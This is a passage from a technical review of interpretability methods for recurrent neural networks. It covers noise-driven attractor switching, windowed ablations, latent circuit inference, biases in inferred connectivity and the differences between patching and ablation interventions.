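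If there were offsets, a more thorough search for fixed points would be worthwhile. Runs from random states can miss even stable fixed points if they attract only a small region of states. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) presents an algorithm designed to find all the fixed points and cycles of ReLU networks.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, built noisy networks that switch among several attractors, some in response to an input and some on their own in a fixed order. They used a different activation function from Torre's, included constant inputs, and fitted the weights directly to equations with several attractors. So random switching does not require a single fixed point. Torre's result concerns what one architecture learned when trained on output sequences alone.

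### Dividing the state space by residency time

Since the fixed point did not explain the orbit, Torre and colleagues measured the residency time of hidden states along it. They ran the network forward from each state several times with noise and counted the steps until a different logit became the largest. The average count is the state's residency time. For example, if four runs from one state switched after 12, 9, 15 and 8 steps, its residency time would be 11.

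They combined this with two other measurements. The first was how often the leading logit changed between rising and falling before the switch, which it does often when the state wanders. The second was the number of directions in which the Jacobian stretches small displacements.

| Zone | Residency time | Changes between rising and falling | Local behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 steps | About 5 to 20 | Nearly all displacements shrink |
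| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 steps | About 2 to 4 | A few directions stretch |
| Transition | Under 2 steps | Fewer than 1 | Fast, directed movement |

A trajectory lingers in a cluster, drifts into the kick-zone at its edge, and then crosses to the other cluster.

To see where noise matters, they started 30 trajectories from the same state and varied how much of the noise the trajectories shared. Trajectories with independent noise spread apart when they started in a cluster, and some crossed while others turned back, but they stayed close together when they started in a transition. Noise therefore determines when the state leaves a cluster but has little effect on the crossing. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because a residency time under two steps means that most runs switch almost immediately. The definitions do not imply that the trajectories stay close together or that the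 kick-zones are unstable, so these two findings are better evidence that the zones differ.

The paper's printed eigenvalue formula contains an error that would affect anyone repeating the analysis. The paper converts each eigenvalue $\lambda$ to a continuous-time scale with $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ and counts a positive result as unstable. For $\lambda = 0.5$, a direction that shrinks by half at every step, this gives 3, so a stable direction is counted as unstable. Using $(\lambda-1)/(\lambda+1)$ correctly gives −1/3, and counting eigenvalues with $|\lambda| > 1$ avoids the conversion altogether. The mistake is probably only in the text, because every silent ReLU neuron contributes an eigenvalue of 0, which the printed formula turns into 1. If the analysis had used that formula, the clusters would have appeared to have many unstable directions instead of almost none.

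### From zones to six neurons

The Jacobian of this network is $J_t = D_t W$, where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each silent one. The weights are fixed during a run, so the local behaviour can change only when a neuron crosses its threshold. If kick-zones are unstable and clusters are not, some neurons must switch on or off between them.

Torre and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's total drive before ReLU with the state's position on the orbit. In the two-state network, six neurons had a drive that was strongly negative while the state was in a cluster, close to zero in the kick-zone and positive during the transition. Three became active when the state left one cluster, and the other three when it left the second. Torre and colleagues call these six "kick neurons". In the kick-zone, they are so close to threshold that a small fluctuation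 determines whether they fire.

The recurrent weights suggest where the fluctuation comes from. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, connect to the kick neurons, and each group excites one triplet and inhibits the other. The neurons within each group and each triplet excite one another. The two groups inhibit each other, and so do the two triplets.

A small example shows why this wiring could accumulate noise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activity of the two large groups, and suppose each group's activity at the next step is 0.5 times its own current activity minus 0.45 times the other's. While both are active, their sum shrinks to 5% of its value at every step, but their difference shrinks only to 95%, which gives the difference a time constant of about 20 steps. If new noise arrives at every step, the typical size of the difference grows to 3.2 times what one step of noise would produce.

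Suppose, by contrast, that each neuron in a triplet excites the other two with weight 0.6. These connections have no effect while all three neurons are silent, but once all three are active, their shared activity grows by 20% at every step. Noise can therefore build up slowly in the large groups until it pushes a triplet over its threshold, after which the triplet's own excitation moves the network away from its current state. These weights are invented, but their signs match those in the trained network.

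The plots of individual kick neurons show activity that lasts longer than a brief kick. Each triplet is silent in the cluster the state leaves but stays active in the one it enters. Its activity therefore also marks which cluster the network is in, and may help hold the state there. The correlations and weights alone can't separate these two roles.

### Silencing, doubling and cutting the noise

To test the proposed circuit, Torre and colleagues started the two-state network in each cluster and ran it for 60 steps. They either multiplied the activity of the kick neurons by a factor or multiplied the noise reaching them from the large groups by the same factor. Every altered run had the same starting state and noise as an unaltered run, so any difference between the two came from the intervention.

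Scaling the kick neurons by a factor of 0, which silences them, kept the state in its starting cluster. Scaling only their noise drive by 0 and leaving the neurons intact had the same effect. Scaling either one by a factor of 2 made the state overshoot the opposite cluster. In a control, altering neurons outside the two large groups did not stop the switching.

The silencing result is good evidence that the kick neurons are necessary for switching in this network. If the network follows its target, a run has only about a 5% chance of going 60 steps without a switch ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$), so several trapped runs would be unlikely by chance, even without the matched comparison. Zero is a natural value to use because a triplet is already silent in the cluster it helps the state leave, so the intervention changes nothing until the neurons would have fired.

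Cutting the noise drive supports the more specific claim that the kick neurons need fluctuations from the large groups to fire. The control makes it less likely that removing noise anywhere would have had the same effect, but the strength of this evidence depends on whether the control neurons supplied a similar amount of noise.

The interventions also changed the Jacobian. A factor of 0 removed its critical eigenvalue pairs, Torre and colleagues' term for complex pairs that lie near the boundary between decay and growth and are associated with rotation around the orbit. A factor of 2 left the number of these pairs unchanged. This agrees with the trajectories but adds little independent support, because the Jacobian depends on which neurons are active, so a state trapped in a cluster will have that cluster's eigenvalues.

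None of these experiments tested whether the proposed circuit is sufficient, because Torre and colleagues never ran it with everything else ablated. Doubling showed that kick neurons affect how far the state travels once they are active. It didn't test whether they can cause a switch, because doubling zero activity leaves a silent triplet silent. A direct test would be to set a silent triplet to its usual transition activity while the state is resting in a cluster, and check whether the state crosses.

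The experiments also applied each factor throughout the run. Silencing a triplet only during the few steps of a crossing in some runs, and only after arrival in others, would show whether it triggers the switch, holds the new state, or does both.

### Random switching or a rhythm

Torre and colleagues liken the mechanism to self-induced stochastic resonance, in which noise alone makes a resting system oscillate regularly. *Self-induced stochastic resonance* (Savaliya and Yamakou, 2025) describes the conditions for it. The system has only stable fixed points when there is no noise, it receives no periodic input, and one variable changes much more slowly than another. At the right noise level, the time noise takes to push the system out of a state matches the timescale of the slow variable, and the system escapes at nearly regular intervals.

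Savaliya and Yamakou measure regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. It is close to 0 for a steady rhythm and 1 for events that occur at random at a constant rate. In the two-state Markov model, the coefficient is 0.97 for the length of a stay and 0.69 for a full cycle of two stays. A network that reproduces the model accurately therefore can't have a steady rhythm.

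Torre and colleagues describe the switching as quasi-periodic but do not report this coefficient, and most of their checks on the output could not show whether the switching was regular. Over a long run, a network that changed state exactly every 20 steps would match the two-state model on how often each symbol appears, how often each symbol follows each other symbol, and how often the output changes. Their remaining check, the distance between whole sequences after matching, can detect such regularity. The trained networks scored close to the distance between two sets of sequences from the Markov model itself, which suggests that their switching was irregular. If so, the kick circuit could still work as described, but resonance would be a loose analogy for it. Noise also enters differently, acting on the fast variable in Savaliya and Yamakou's model but accumulating in the slow groups in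 Torre's account.

### Other Markov models

Torre and colleagues also trained networks on five other hidden Markov models. Three are longer chains, with three, four or five states whose preferred symbol shifts gradually from 1 to 3. One has three states that all connect to one another, and one has four states in a ring. They did not repeat every analysis on every model.

| Result | Markov models tested |
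|---|---|
| Fixed point without input, orbits with noise | All six |
| Clusters, kick-zones and transitions | All six |
| Trajectories from one state under different noise | Four chains, including the two-state model |
| Signs of the weights among kick neurons and large groups | Four chains and the fully connected model |
| Silencing, doubling and controls | Two-state model only |

The longer chains show that the network does not copy the Markov model's states one by one. A network trained on five states still had only two slow regions. It produced the intermediate mixtures of symbols by changing how the output weights lined up with the orbit. This pattern appeared in the average over three trained networks for each chain.

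The fully connected model produced three orbits, each joining two of three slow regions. Torre and colleagues found kick neurons and the same pattern of signs for each orbit, and they propose that the network reuses one mechanism three times. But they identified the large groups separately for each orbit, which made the expected pattern easier to find. They also did not silence one orbit's kick neurons to see whether the other two orbits kept working.

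Torre and colleagues analysed the orbits, zones and weights of one trained network per Markov model. They trained three seeds per configuration and kept those that converged, but used the repeats mainly to check the output statistics. The general picture of slow regions and fast crossings is therefore supported by six networks, each trained on a different task, while the causal evidence for kick neurons comes from one network.

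## Extracting a circuit automatically and checking the method on known circuits

Torre and colleagues found their six kick neurons by plotting each neuron's drive against the state's position on its orbit. This worked only because they had a good idea of where to look. Two newer methods automate more of the search. One scores every unit in each short time window and lists which units matter and when. The other fits a much smaller network to the large network's activity and treats the small network's connections as the circuit.

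### Ablating one window at a time

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025 workshop paper) and its conference version, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026), combine ablations confined to short time windows with Jacobians computed along the hidden state's path. The simplest analysis of this kind has four steps.

1. Run the trained network on a set of trials and save every hidden state.
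2. Divide the trial into windows. For each unit $i$ and each window from step $s$ to step $e$, rerun the trials with the unit's activity replaced by a value $c_i$ inside the window. Record how much the task error $L$ rises:
$$\Delta_i(s,e) = L(h_{i,t} \leftarrow c_i \text{ for } s \le t \le e) - L(\text{unaltered run}).$$
3. In each window, keep the units whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. At every step, compute the Jacobian $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ at the state the network actually visits. For the units kept in step 3, read its entries as the influence of one unit on another at that moment.

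Neuroscientists call the matrix in step 4 effective connectivity, to distinguish it from the fixed wiring. Influence over several time steps is the product $J_e J_{e-1} \cdots J_{s+1}$. The ablations take the most computation. For a network of 150 units, with 60-step trials cut into six windows, ablating each unit in each window takes 900 altered runs of the whole trial set.

The window length is a compromise. With a single-step window, the network may recover, as the lamp network did after one of its ablations. A window as long as the trial turns the method into an ordinary ablation, which gives no information about timing. The replacement value $c_i$ also affects the scores.

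The one-unit memory, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, shows what the Jacobians add. Its recurrent weight is always 2, but its effective connection from one step to the next is the slope $2(1-h_t^2)$, which is about 0.17 at rest. A pulse of 2 raises the slope to 1.99, and over the next five steps the slope falls to 1.94, 1.79, 1.35, 0.67 and 0.29. The product of the first four slopes, 1.99 through 1.35, is about nine, so a small displacement present just before the pulse grows about ninefold in four steps. Over four steps at rest, it would have shrunk to less than a thousandth of its size.

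Jacobians only describe small changes, though. Every neuron in the lamp network has a hard threshold, so a tiny change in one neuron alters nothing at almost every state. The Jacobian is zero at those states, even though the network computes through its connections. Neurons near saturation cause a milder version of the same problem. For this reason, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) avoids relying on a single operating point when it compares models of a simulated zebrafish with the true circuit by the distance between their Jacobians. Combining Jacobians across states is reasonable for studying static wiring, but it discards the timing that a windowed analysis is supposed to preserve.

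Ablations and Jacobians can also disagree in the other direction. Setting a silent ReLU neuron to zero changes nothing, yet its outgoing entries in the Jacobian may be large, because they describe what would happen if the neuron became slightly active. It makes sense to use both and look closely at the units where they disagree.

### Tests on networks with known answers

The workshop paper's first test used a ring attractor, a network that stores an angle as a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. The bump can stay put, travel around the ring or jump to a new place. The method recovered the neurons underlying all three behaviors. A ring attractor is a good test because an analysis that averaged over the whole run would tend to fail to separate the neurons that hold the bump from those that move it.

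In the second test, the network had to infer the hidden state of a hidden Markov model from its outputs, roughly the reverse of Torre's task. The extracted circuits decoded the hidden state as accurately as the full network and were robust to noise. This result is weaker evidence that the method picked the right neurons. If 50 neurons carry copies of the same signal, many different sets of ten could support accurate decoding, including sets that the network doesn't use to produce its output.

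*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* reports that, across synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovers the circuits the network uses with high precision and is more robust than selecting neurons by correlation. This advantage is expected because an unused copy of the lamp's status correlates perfectly with the answer but has an ablation score of zero.

Precision is the share of selected units that belong to the true circuit, so it doesn't reflect the units a method misses. If the true circuit has 20 units and the method returns five of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% but its recall, the share of the true circuit that it finds, is 25%. An analyst needs both numbers to claim that a circuit is complete.

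The workshop paper then applied the method to a network trained on a context-dependent flip-flop task. Each neuron had to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, a constraint known as Dale's law. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuits, while the switching circuits recruited inhibitory neurons at the moments of transition. The role of excitation in memory is plausible, since self-excitation also gives the one-unit memory its two stable states. But training produced this network, so there was no known circuit to compare the result with. The example demonstrates the method but is a weaker test of it than the ring attractor.

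The conference version applies the method to recurrent networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. This dataset contains recordings from the visual cortex of mice as they detect changes in a stream of images. The analysis found that VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cells named after a peptide they produce, help the networks process unexpected stimuli. It also found causal contributions at specific times that static analyses missed. Further experiments suggested that the intrinsic timing of the VIP units drives the network's prediction errors, which signal that a stimulus differs from what came before.

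The paper describes VIP involvement as already known, so recovering it is a useful sanity check. The claim about timing is newer and harder to assess. The ablations removed units from a model of the mouse's cortex, so they show how the model works. They don't establish that the mouse's cortex works the same way, because a model can fit the recordings well and still use a different mechanism.

### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

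Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, start from the idea that a large network's activity may be a small circuit's activity spread over many neurons. Their model is

$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot{x} = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}x + w_{\text{in}}u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}x.$$

Here $y$ is the activity of the large network's $N$ units, $u$ is the task input, and $z$ is the output. The vector $x$ holds the activity of a few nodes, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, and $f$ is ReLU. Each column of $Q$ is the pattern across the large network that represents one node. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

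The fitting procedure is as follows.

1. Record $y$, $u$ and $z$ on many trials and set some trials aside for testing.
2. Choose the nodes. For a context-dependent task like that of Mante and colleagues, Langdon and Engel used eight: two for context, two for motion, two for colour and two for the choice.
3. Let each input drive only its own node and each output read only from its own choice node. This fixes what every node stands for. Start $w_{\text{rec}}$ and $Q$ at random.
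4. Simulate the small circuit and adjust all its parameters, including $Q$, to reduce the squared error
$$L = \sum_{k,t} \lVert y - Qx\rVert^2 + \lVert z - w_{\text{out}}x\rVert^2$$
over trials $k$ and times $t$.
5. Repeat from 100 random starts, keep the ten circuits that best fit the test trials, and check that their connections agree.

Ordinary gradient descent would not keep the columns of $Q$ perpendicular. Langdon and Engel therefore adjust an unrestricted square matrix $B$, compute $A = B - B^\top$, and take the first $n$ columns of $(I+A)(I-A)^{-1}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. These columns are perpendicular for any $B$. They use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 128 trials, and stop once the loss has not improved by 0.001 for 25 epochs. A later application, *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive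 tasks*, first compresses the activity to 30 principal components, which keep over 99% of the variance.

Step 4 uses the large network's activity but never its weights. If the fit is perfect, and the states vary in enough directions, the weights must satisfy

$$Q^\top W_{\text{rec}}\,Q = w_{\text{rec}}.$$

Suppose a network has three neurons, where node 1 is the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0), node 2 is neuron 3 alone, and neurons 1 and 2 inhibit neuron 3 with weights −0.6 and −0.8. The connection from node 1 to node 2 is 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −1. Adding 0.3 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second halves this connection. Adding 0.8 to the first and subtracting 0.6 from the second changes the weights more but leaves the connection at −1. So two networks can have very different weights and still share a latent circuit.

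In general, changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ means adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^\top$ to the large network's weights, where $q_i$ is column $i$ of $Q$. A claim about the small diagram therefore translates into a specific intervention on the large network.

### Suppression of the irrelevant input

Langdon and Engel applied this method to a network with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units. The eight-node circuit explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test trials. Each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the feature irrelevant in that context, and the sensory nodes excited the matching choice nodes.

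They checked this mechanism against the large network's activity, its weights and the effects of editing those weights. Along the circuit's colour axis, the large network's activity separated by colour only in the colour context, and along the motion axis it separated by motion only in the motion context. The matrix $Q^\top W_{\text{rec}}Q$, computed from the large network's weights, correlated at 0.89 with the fitted connections. The small circuit predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes would make colour influence choices in the motion context, and the corresponding change to the large network's weights had that effect. The circuit also correctly predicted that weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node would make right choices rarer in the colour context. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since a circuit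 that merely summarised the activity would not be expected to predict the effects of editing weights that were not used to fit it.

Any eight-node circuit able to do the task might still have looked like this, whatever activity it was fitted to. To test this, Langdon and Engel shuffled the activity among trial conditions, kept the inputs and outputs paired, and fitted 500 circuits to the result. These circuits also did the task, but they resembled the best original circuit less than the other fits to the real activity did. The fitted circuit therefore depended on the activity, although this test does not rule out that many of the circuits fitted to shuffled activity also used some form of suppression. All 200 networks that Langdon and Engel trained used the mechanism, though its details differed.

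Mante and colleagues found that a motion pulse pushed the state about equally far in both contexts, which seems to contradict suppression. Langdon and Engel found the same selection vector in their own networks and regard it as a local, linear description of the inhibition. They also trained a linear decoder to read motion from the activity. Motion was just as visible along the decoder's axis when it was irrelevant as when it was relevant. But the network did not use this irrelevant information, since pushing the state along that axis hardly affected choices, while an equal push along the latent circuit's motion axis shifted them.

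The evidence from the monkeys is weaker. When Langdon and Engel fitted the circuit to the recordings from Mante's experiment, it again suppressed irrelevant features, but the activity it described accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey and 7% in the other. When they fitted a model without recurrent connections between nodes to the same recordings, they found little suppression, so the conclusion depends on which model the analyst fits. Suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, as predicted, but nobody could perturb the monkeys' latent connections to test the mechanism.

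### How a good fit can hide a wrong mechanism

Das and Fiete, in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), found that strong recurrence biases inferred connectivity. According to the Fiete Lab, this bias remains regardless of data volume, even if every neuron is recorded. Strong recurrence makes neurons highly correlated, so inference methods tend to report connections between neurons that aren't connected. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) traces the error to a mismatch between the system's true dynamics and the model used for inference.

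For example, if neuron C receives input only from B and saturates at 1, its next value is the smaller of B and 1. A third neuron, A, is correlated with B, and the network only visits three combinations of (A, B): (0,0), (0,1) and (1,2). C's next values are then 0, 1 and 1, which the linear model C = B − A predicts exactly. That model includes an inhibitory connection from A to C that does not exist in the network, and more data from the same three states will never remove it. A single visit to (0,2) would contradict the model, because C's next value would be 1 and the model predicts 2.

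Das and Fiete's proposed remedy follows the same logic by briefly suppressing the network with a simple input and recording its activity far from equilibrium. With enough such data, even simple correlations could outperform sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

Unrecorded neurons produce false connections more directly. Suppose an unrecorded neuron drives A after one step and B after two. A's activity then perfectly predicts B's one step later, so a model of only A and B will include a connection from A to B. Silencing A silences B in the model but has no effect on B in the real circuit.

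Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), showed that missing neurons can also produce a false attractor. They built two networks that add up an input over time, a line attractor and a feedforward chain. The chain holds the total by passing activity from one pattern to the next. All the eigenvalues of its recurrent weights are zero, so none of its patterns sustains itself.

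Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent dimensions. Both fits were excellent, and both models were line attractors. A common score for line attractors is $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants, and earlier studies used a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest. For the chain, the line attractor was an artefact, because a model with few neurons has no room for a long chain and can only produce a long memory through slow decay.

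For linear networks driven by noise, they derive what the fitted weights will be after unlimited recording. Let $B$ now be the true recurrent weights and $S$ the covariance of the activity, and let subscripts $o$ and $h$ mark observed and hidden neurons. Without regularisation, their formula reduces to

$$\hat{A} = B_{oo} + B_{oh}\,S_{ho}\,S_{oo}^{-1}.$$

The first term is the true connectivity. The second is the hidden neurons' influence, which the fit attributes to the observed neurons correlated with them. Suppose two neurons receive equal, independent noise, the first drives the second with weight 4, and neither excites itself. If only the second is recorded, $S_{ho}/S_{oo}$ is 1/4.5, and the fit gives the second neuron a self-connection of 4/4.5, or about 0.89, which makes its time constant appear to be nine times its real value.

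Partial observation does less harm when the true connections are symmetric. In that case, Qian and colleagues found no spurious attractors, and real line attractors were correctly identified. In nonlinear networks, partial observation could add stable fixed points and cycles that the original lacked. An analyst can record the full state of an artificial network but may still choose to use only part of it, for example by fitting a model to an LSTM's hidden state without its cell state, or to a few principal components.

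Unknown input is a separate difficulty, because activity driven from outside the circuit can look as if recurrent connections produced it. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model of motor cortex in which both the recurrent connections and the inputs could vary. The error was essentially the same over a large range of solutions, from no recurrence to strong connections between neurons that prefer similar directions.

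*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) contains what looks like an example of this confusion, although the paper presents it as a success. The method generates a separate set of recurrent weights for each condition. In one test, the activity came from a network with fixed recurrent weights, and only the frequency of its sine-wave input changed, from 1 to 10 Hz. As the frequency rose, the eigenvalues of JEDI's weights spread further along the imaginary axis, meaning faster rotation. These eigenvalues describe the activity well, but JEDI's equations have no term for a time-varying input, so the method had to represent the input's rhythm as if the recurrent weights produced it.

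### Scoring the dynamics as well as the fit

Versteeg and colleagues created the Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark in 2025 to evaluate models of neural dynamics. Two of its measures, rate $R^2$ and state $R^2$, appear in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath, 2022). Rate $R^2$ measures how well a model reproduces the neurons' true firing rates. State $R^2$ measures how much of the variance in the model's state can be explained by a linear map (plus a constant) from the true state. For example, suppose a model's state consists of two numbers with equal variance, one that tracks the true state and one that oscillates independently of it and doesn't affect the output. The model's rate $R^2$ can be 1 while its state $R^2$ is 0.5.

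Versteeg and colleagues simulated spiking neurons driven by a chaotic system with three variables. They then fitted the activity with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and with a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a small network computes the state's rate of change. The GRU needed a ten-dimensional state to reconstruct the activity as well as the neural ODE did with three dimensions. Larger GRUs fitted well, but their state $R^2$ never rose above 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the three-dimensional neural ODE. The GRUs also behaved qualitatively unlike the true system near their fixed points.

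The Princeton thesis *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025) tested the benchmark's measures on models of a decision task. Rate $R^2$ was robust across models, while state $R^2$ was reliable only for low-dimensional ones. The thesis also compared fixed points and time constants, and found that some models fitted the data without preserving the original network's characteristic timescales. Neither $R^2$ is designed to detect this error, which is the most important one for anyone who plans to interpret eigenvalues.

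An analyst can compute state $R^2$ for a trained network because its full hidden state is available, whereas the true state of a real brain is unknown. Reporting only the fit to outputs or to a sample of units is therefore hard to justify for a trained network.

### What a planted circuit can test

Recovering a planted circuit shows that a method can find circuits of that kind, at that size and noise level. It also gives an error rate, which is useful because the true circuit in a trained network is unknown. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* recovered the wiring of 1,000 simulated neurons with under 1% of connections misclassified in ideal conditions, and found a hidden chain of neuron groups that fire in sequence. But 1,000 neurons have 999,000 possible directed connections, so a 1% error rate would mean about 10,000 mistakes. Whether that is good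 enough depends on how many real connections there are and which ones the analysis needs.

Planted circuits also tend to suit the method under test. In one JEDI experiment, the network that generated the data had recurrent weights of rank 5, and the version of JEDI that generalised best was also restricted to rank 5. Langdon and Engel did better on this point because they fitted ReLU circuits to networks with a smoother activation function. They found that the mismatch made little difference.

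A trained network may have features that a planted one lacks, and redundancy is a likely example. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero, so a windowed search will drop the whole mechanism. A planted network with a deliberate backup would reveal this weakness, unlike a ring attractor in which every neuron has a distinct place.

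The most informative planted tests use pairs of networks that behave alike through different mechanisms. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the fitting method gave the same answer for a line attractor and a chain. If they had tested only the line attractor, the method would have passed.

Recovering known circuits tests the method, but the trained network still needs to be tested with interventions, preferably of a kind not used in fitting. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* did this for models fitted to brain recordings, using experiments that switched neurons on or off with light. The generic recurrent networks that most researchers use predicted the results poorly. Some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions both in simulation and in mice.

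## Choosing an intervention when the state is carried forward

Switching off part of a recurrent network can mean several different experiments. An analyst must decide whether to change the state or only what enters it, how long to maintain the change, what value to substitute, and how much of the state to replace. Every later step builds on the changed state, so these choices can determine the result.

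### Four choices

Suppose a network keeps a running total, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, and receives the inputs 3, 2 and 4. Its state is 3, then 5, then 9. Zeroing the state at step 2 erases the first two inputs, so the final total is 4. Zeroing only the contribution written at step 2 erases one input, so the final total is 7. The first intervention tests whether the network depends on anything it has stored so far, while the second tests whether it depends on what it stored at that step. Patching experiments on Mamba involve the same choice.

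A change to the state can last for one step, a window of steps, or every later step. As with windowed ablations, the network can recover from a short change, while a long one makes it hard to tell which steps mattered. A change that lasts to the end can also force a trivial result. For example, holding the running total at zero gives an answer of zero whatever the inputs were, which shows only that the answer comes from the state.

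Zero is a sensible replacement value where it represents no signal, as it does for a silent ReLU neuron. An average over many runs has a more typical size, but it may be a value that no single run produces. A value resampled from another run is one the network actually produces, but it may happen to match the original, and it carries information from the other run.

Finally, the analyst can remove one direction or several. Removing a direction $d$ of length 1 replaces $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. For $h = (2, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product $h \cdot d$ is 2, and the result is $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the network keeps a second copy of the information along another direction, removing $d$ leaves that copy untouched. Removing a larger subspace is more likely to remove the copy, but also more likely to remove unrelated information.

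### The one-unit memory under each intervention

The one-unit memory, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, stores its bit as one of two stable states, ±0.957, which have an unstable point between them at 0. Zero ablation puts the state exactly on that unstable point, which normal runs come near, if at all, only while the bit is flipping. The ablated neuron stays at 0 and stores neither value until a pulse arrives, and even a tiny pulse then sets the bit. A pulse of 0.1 takes the state through 0.10, 0.20, 0.37 and 0.63 towards 0.957, although an intact memory needs a pulse of more than 1.915 to flip. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the network is very sensitive to weak inputs.

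The result of mean ablation depends on the mix of runs in the data. If half the runs hold the positive bit and half hold the negative bit, the mean is 0 and the problem is the same. If three quarters of them hold the positive bit, the mean is about 0.48. Substituting 0.48 flips every negative run permanently, while every positive run returns to 0.957 within a few steps. The neuron then seems to matter only for negative bits, which is an artefact of the mix of runs.

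A patch from a run that holds the opposite bit gives the clearest result. It flips the memory, and the memory stays flipped until another pulse arrives. A patch from a randomly chosen run flips the memory only half the time if the bits are balanced, because the other half of the donor runs hold the same bit.

Researchers usually put patching results on a common scale. The clean run gives the answer under study, and the corrupted run has an altered input and gives a different answer. The patched run is the corrupted run with an activation copied in from the clean one. Taking the output of each run, the normalized patching effect is

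$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. The score can also be negative or exceed 1. It becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close. For example, if the clean output is 0.51 and the corrupted output is 0.50, a patched output of 0.53 scores 3.

If the one-unit memory holds 0.957 in the clean run and −0.957 in the corrupted run, copying the clean state into the corrupted run gives a patching score of 1. Copying only 40% of the difference moves the state to −0.191, which gives a score of 0.4 if the analyst reads the output immediately. The state then falls back to −0.957 and the score drops to 0. If the analyst copies 60% of the difference, the score instead rises from 0.6 to 1. A patching score for a recurrent model therefore means little unless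 the analyst also reports the delay between the patch and the readout.

The full patch scores 1 at every step between the last pulse and the readout. The same bit passes through all of these steps, so their scores shouldn't be added up as if each step were a separate cause.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite verdicts on the same part, even in a model without recurrence or repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealized model in which each part adds a number to a score and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of part $i$. Copying the part from a donor run into a receiver run changes the receiver's score by

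$$c_i(\text{donor}) - c_i(\text{receiver}),$$

while ablating it in the receiver changes the score by $-c_i(\text{receiver})$. The patch measures a difference between two runs and the ablation measures a level in one of them, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

Khemais's construction works for any number of parts from two up. Suppose three parts each contribute −0.5 in the receiver and 1 in the donor, and a constant adds 0.5. The receiver's score is then −1 and the donor's is 3.5. Copying any one part from the donor raises the receiver's score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one part raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Patching alone would suggest that each part controls the answer, and ablating single parts would suggest that none of them matters. The parts are redundant, because the other two keep the score negative when one is ablated. Ablating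 all three raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, which shows that they do matter.

Ablation can also have an effect when patching has none, because patching can't detect a part that does the same thing in both runs. If a part contributes −3 in both runs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score by 3 and may flip the answer.

Khemais also associates redundancy with patching scores above 1, and reports a site in a small trained transformer where a patch overshot while an ablation left most answers correct. Redundancy alone doesn't explain the overshoot. In the three-part example, each patch has a normalized effect of 1.5/4.5, or one third. When contributions add, the scores of everything that differs between the runs sum to 1, so one score can exceed 1 only if another is negative.

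The theorem assumes that changing one part leaves the others unchanged. In Khemais's trained transformers, the idealized model predicted the effects of ablation less well where the parts interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. Recurrent networks usually violate the assumption because every later step responds to the change. Khemais's ablations also edit weights, which for a single component in one forward pass is equivalent to altering the activation. A recurrent network reuses the edited weights at every step, so the equivalent activation ablation must also act at every step.

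### Injecting a converged state into a navigation policy

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a subspace intervention to find which part of an agent's hidden state holds what the agent has learned about a maze. The agent, a GRU, moved around a 10 × 10 grid and saw only the 3 × 3 cells around it. It played repeated episodes in the same maze, and its position was reset between episodes but its hidden state was not, so it could use what it had found earlier. After a few episodes, the agent settled on a route and its hidden state followed the same closed loop each time, with small disturbances to the loop dying away.

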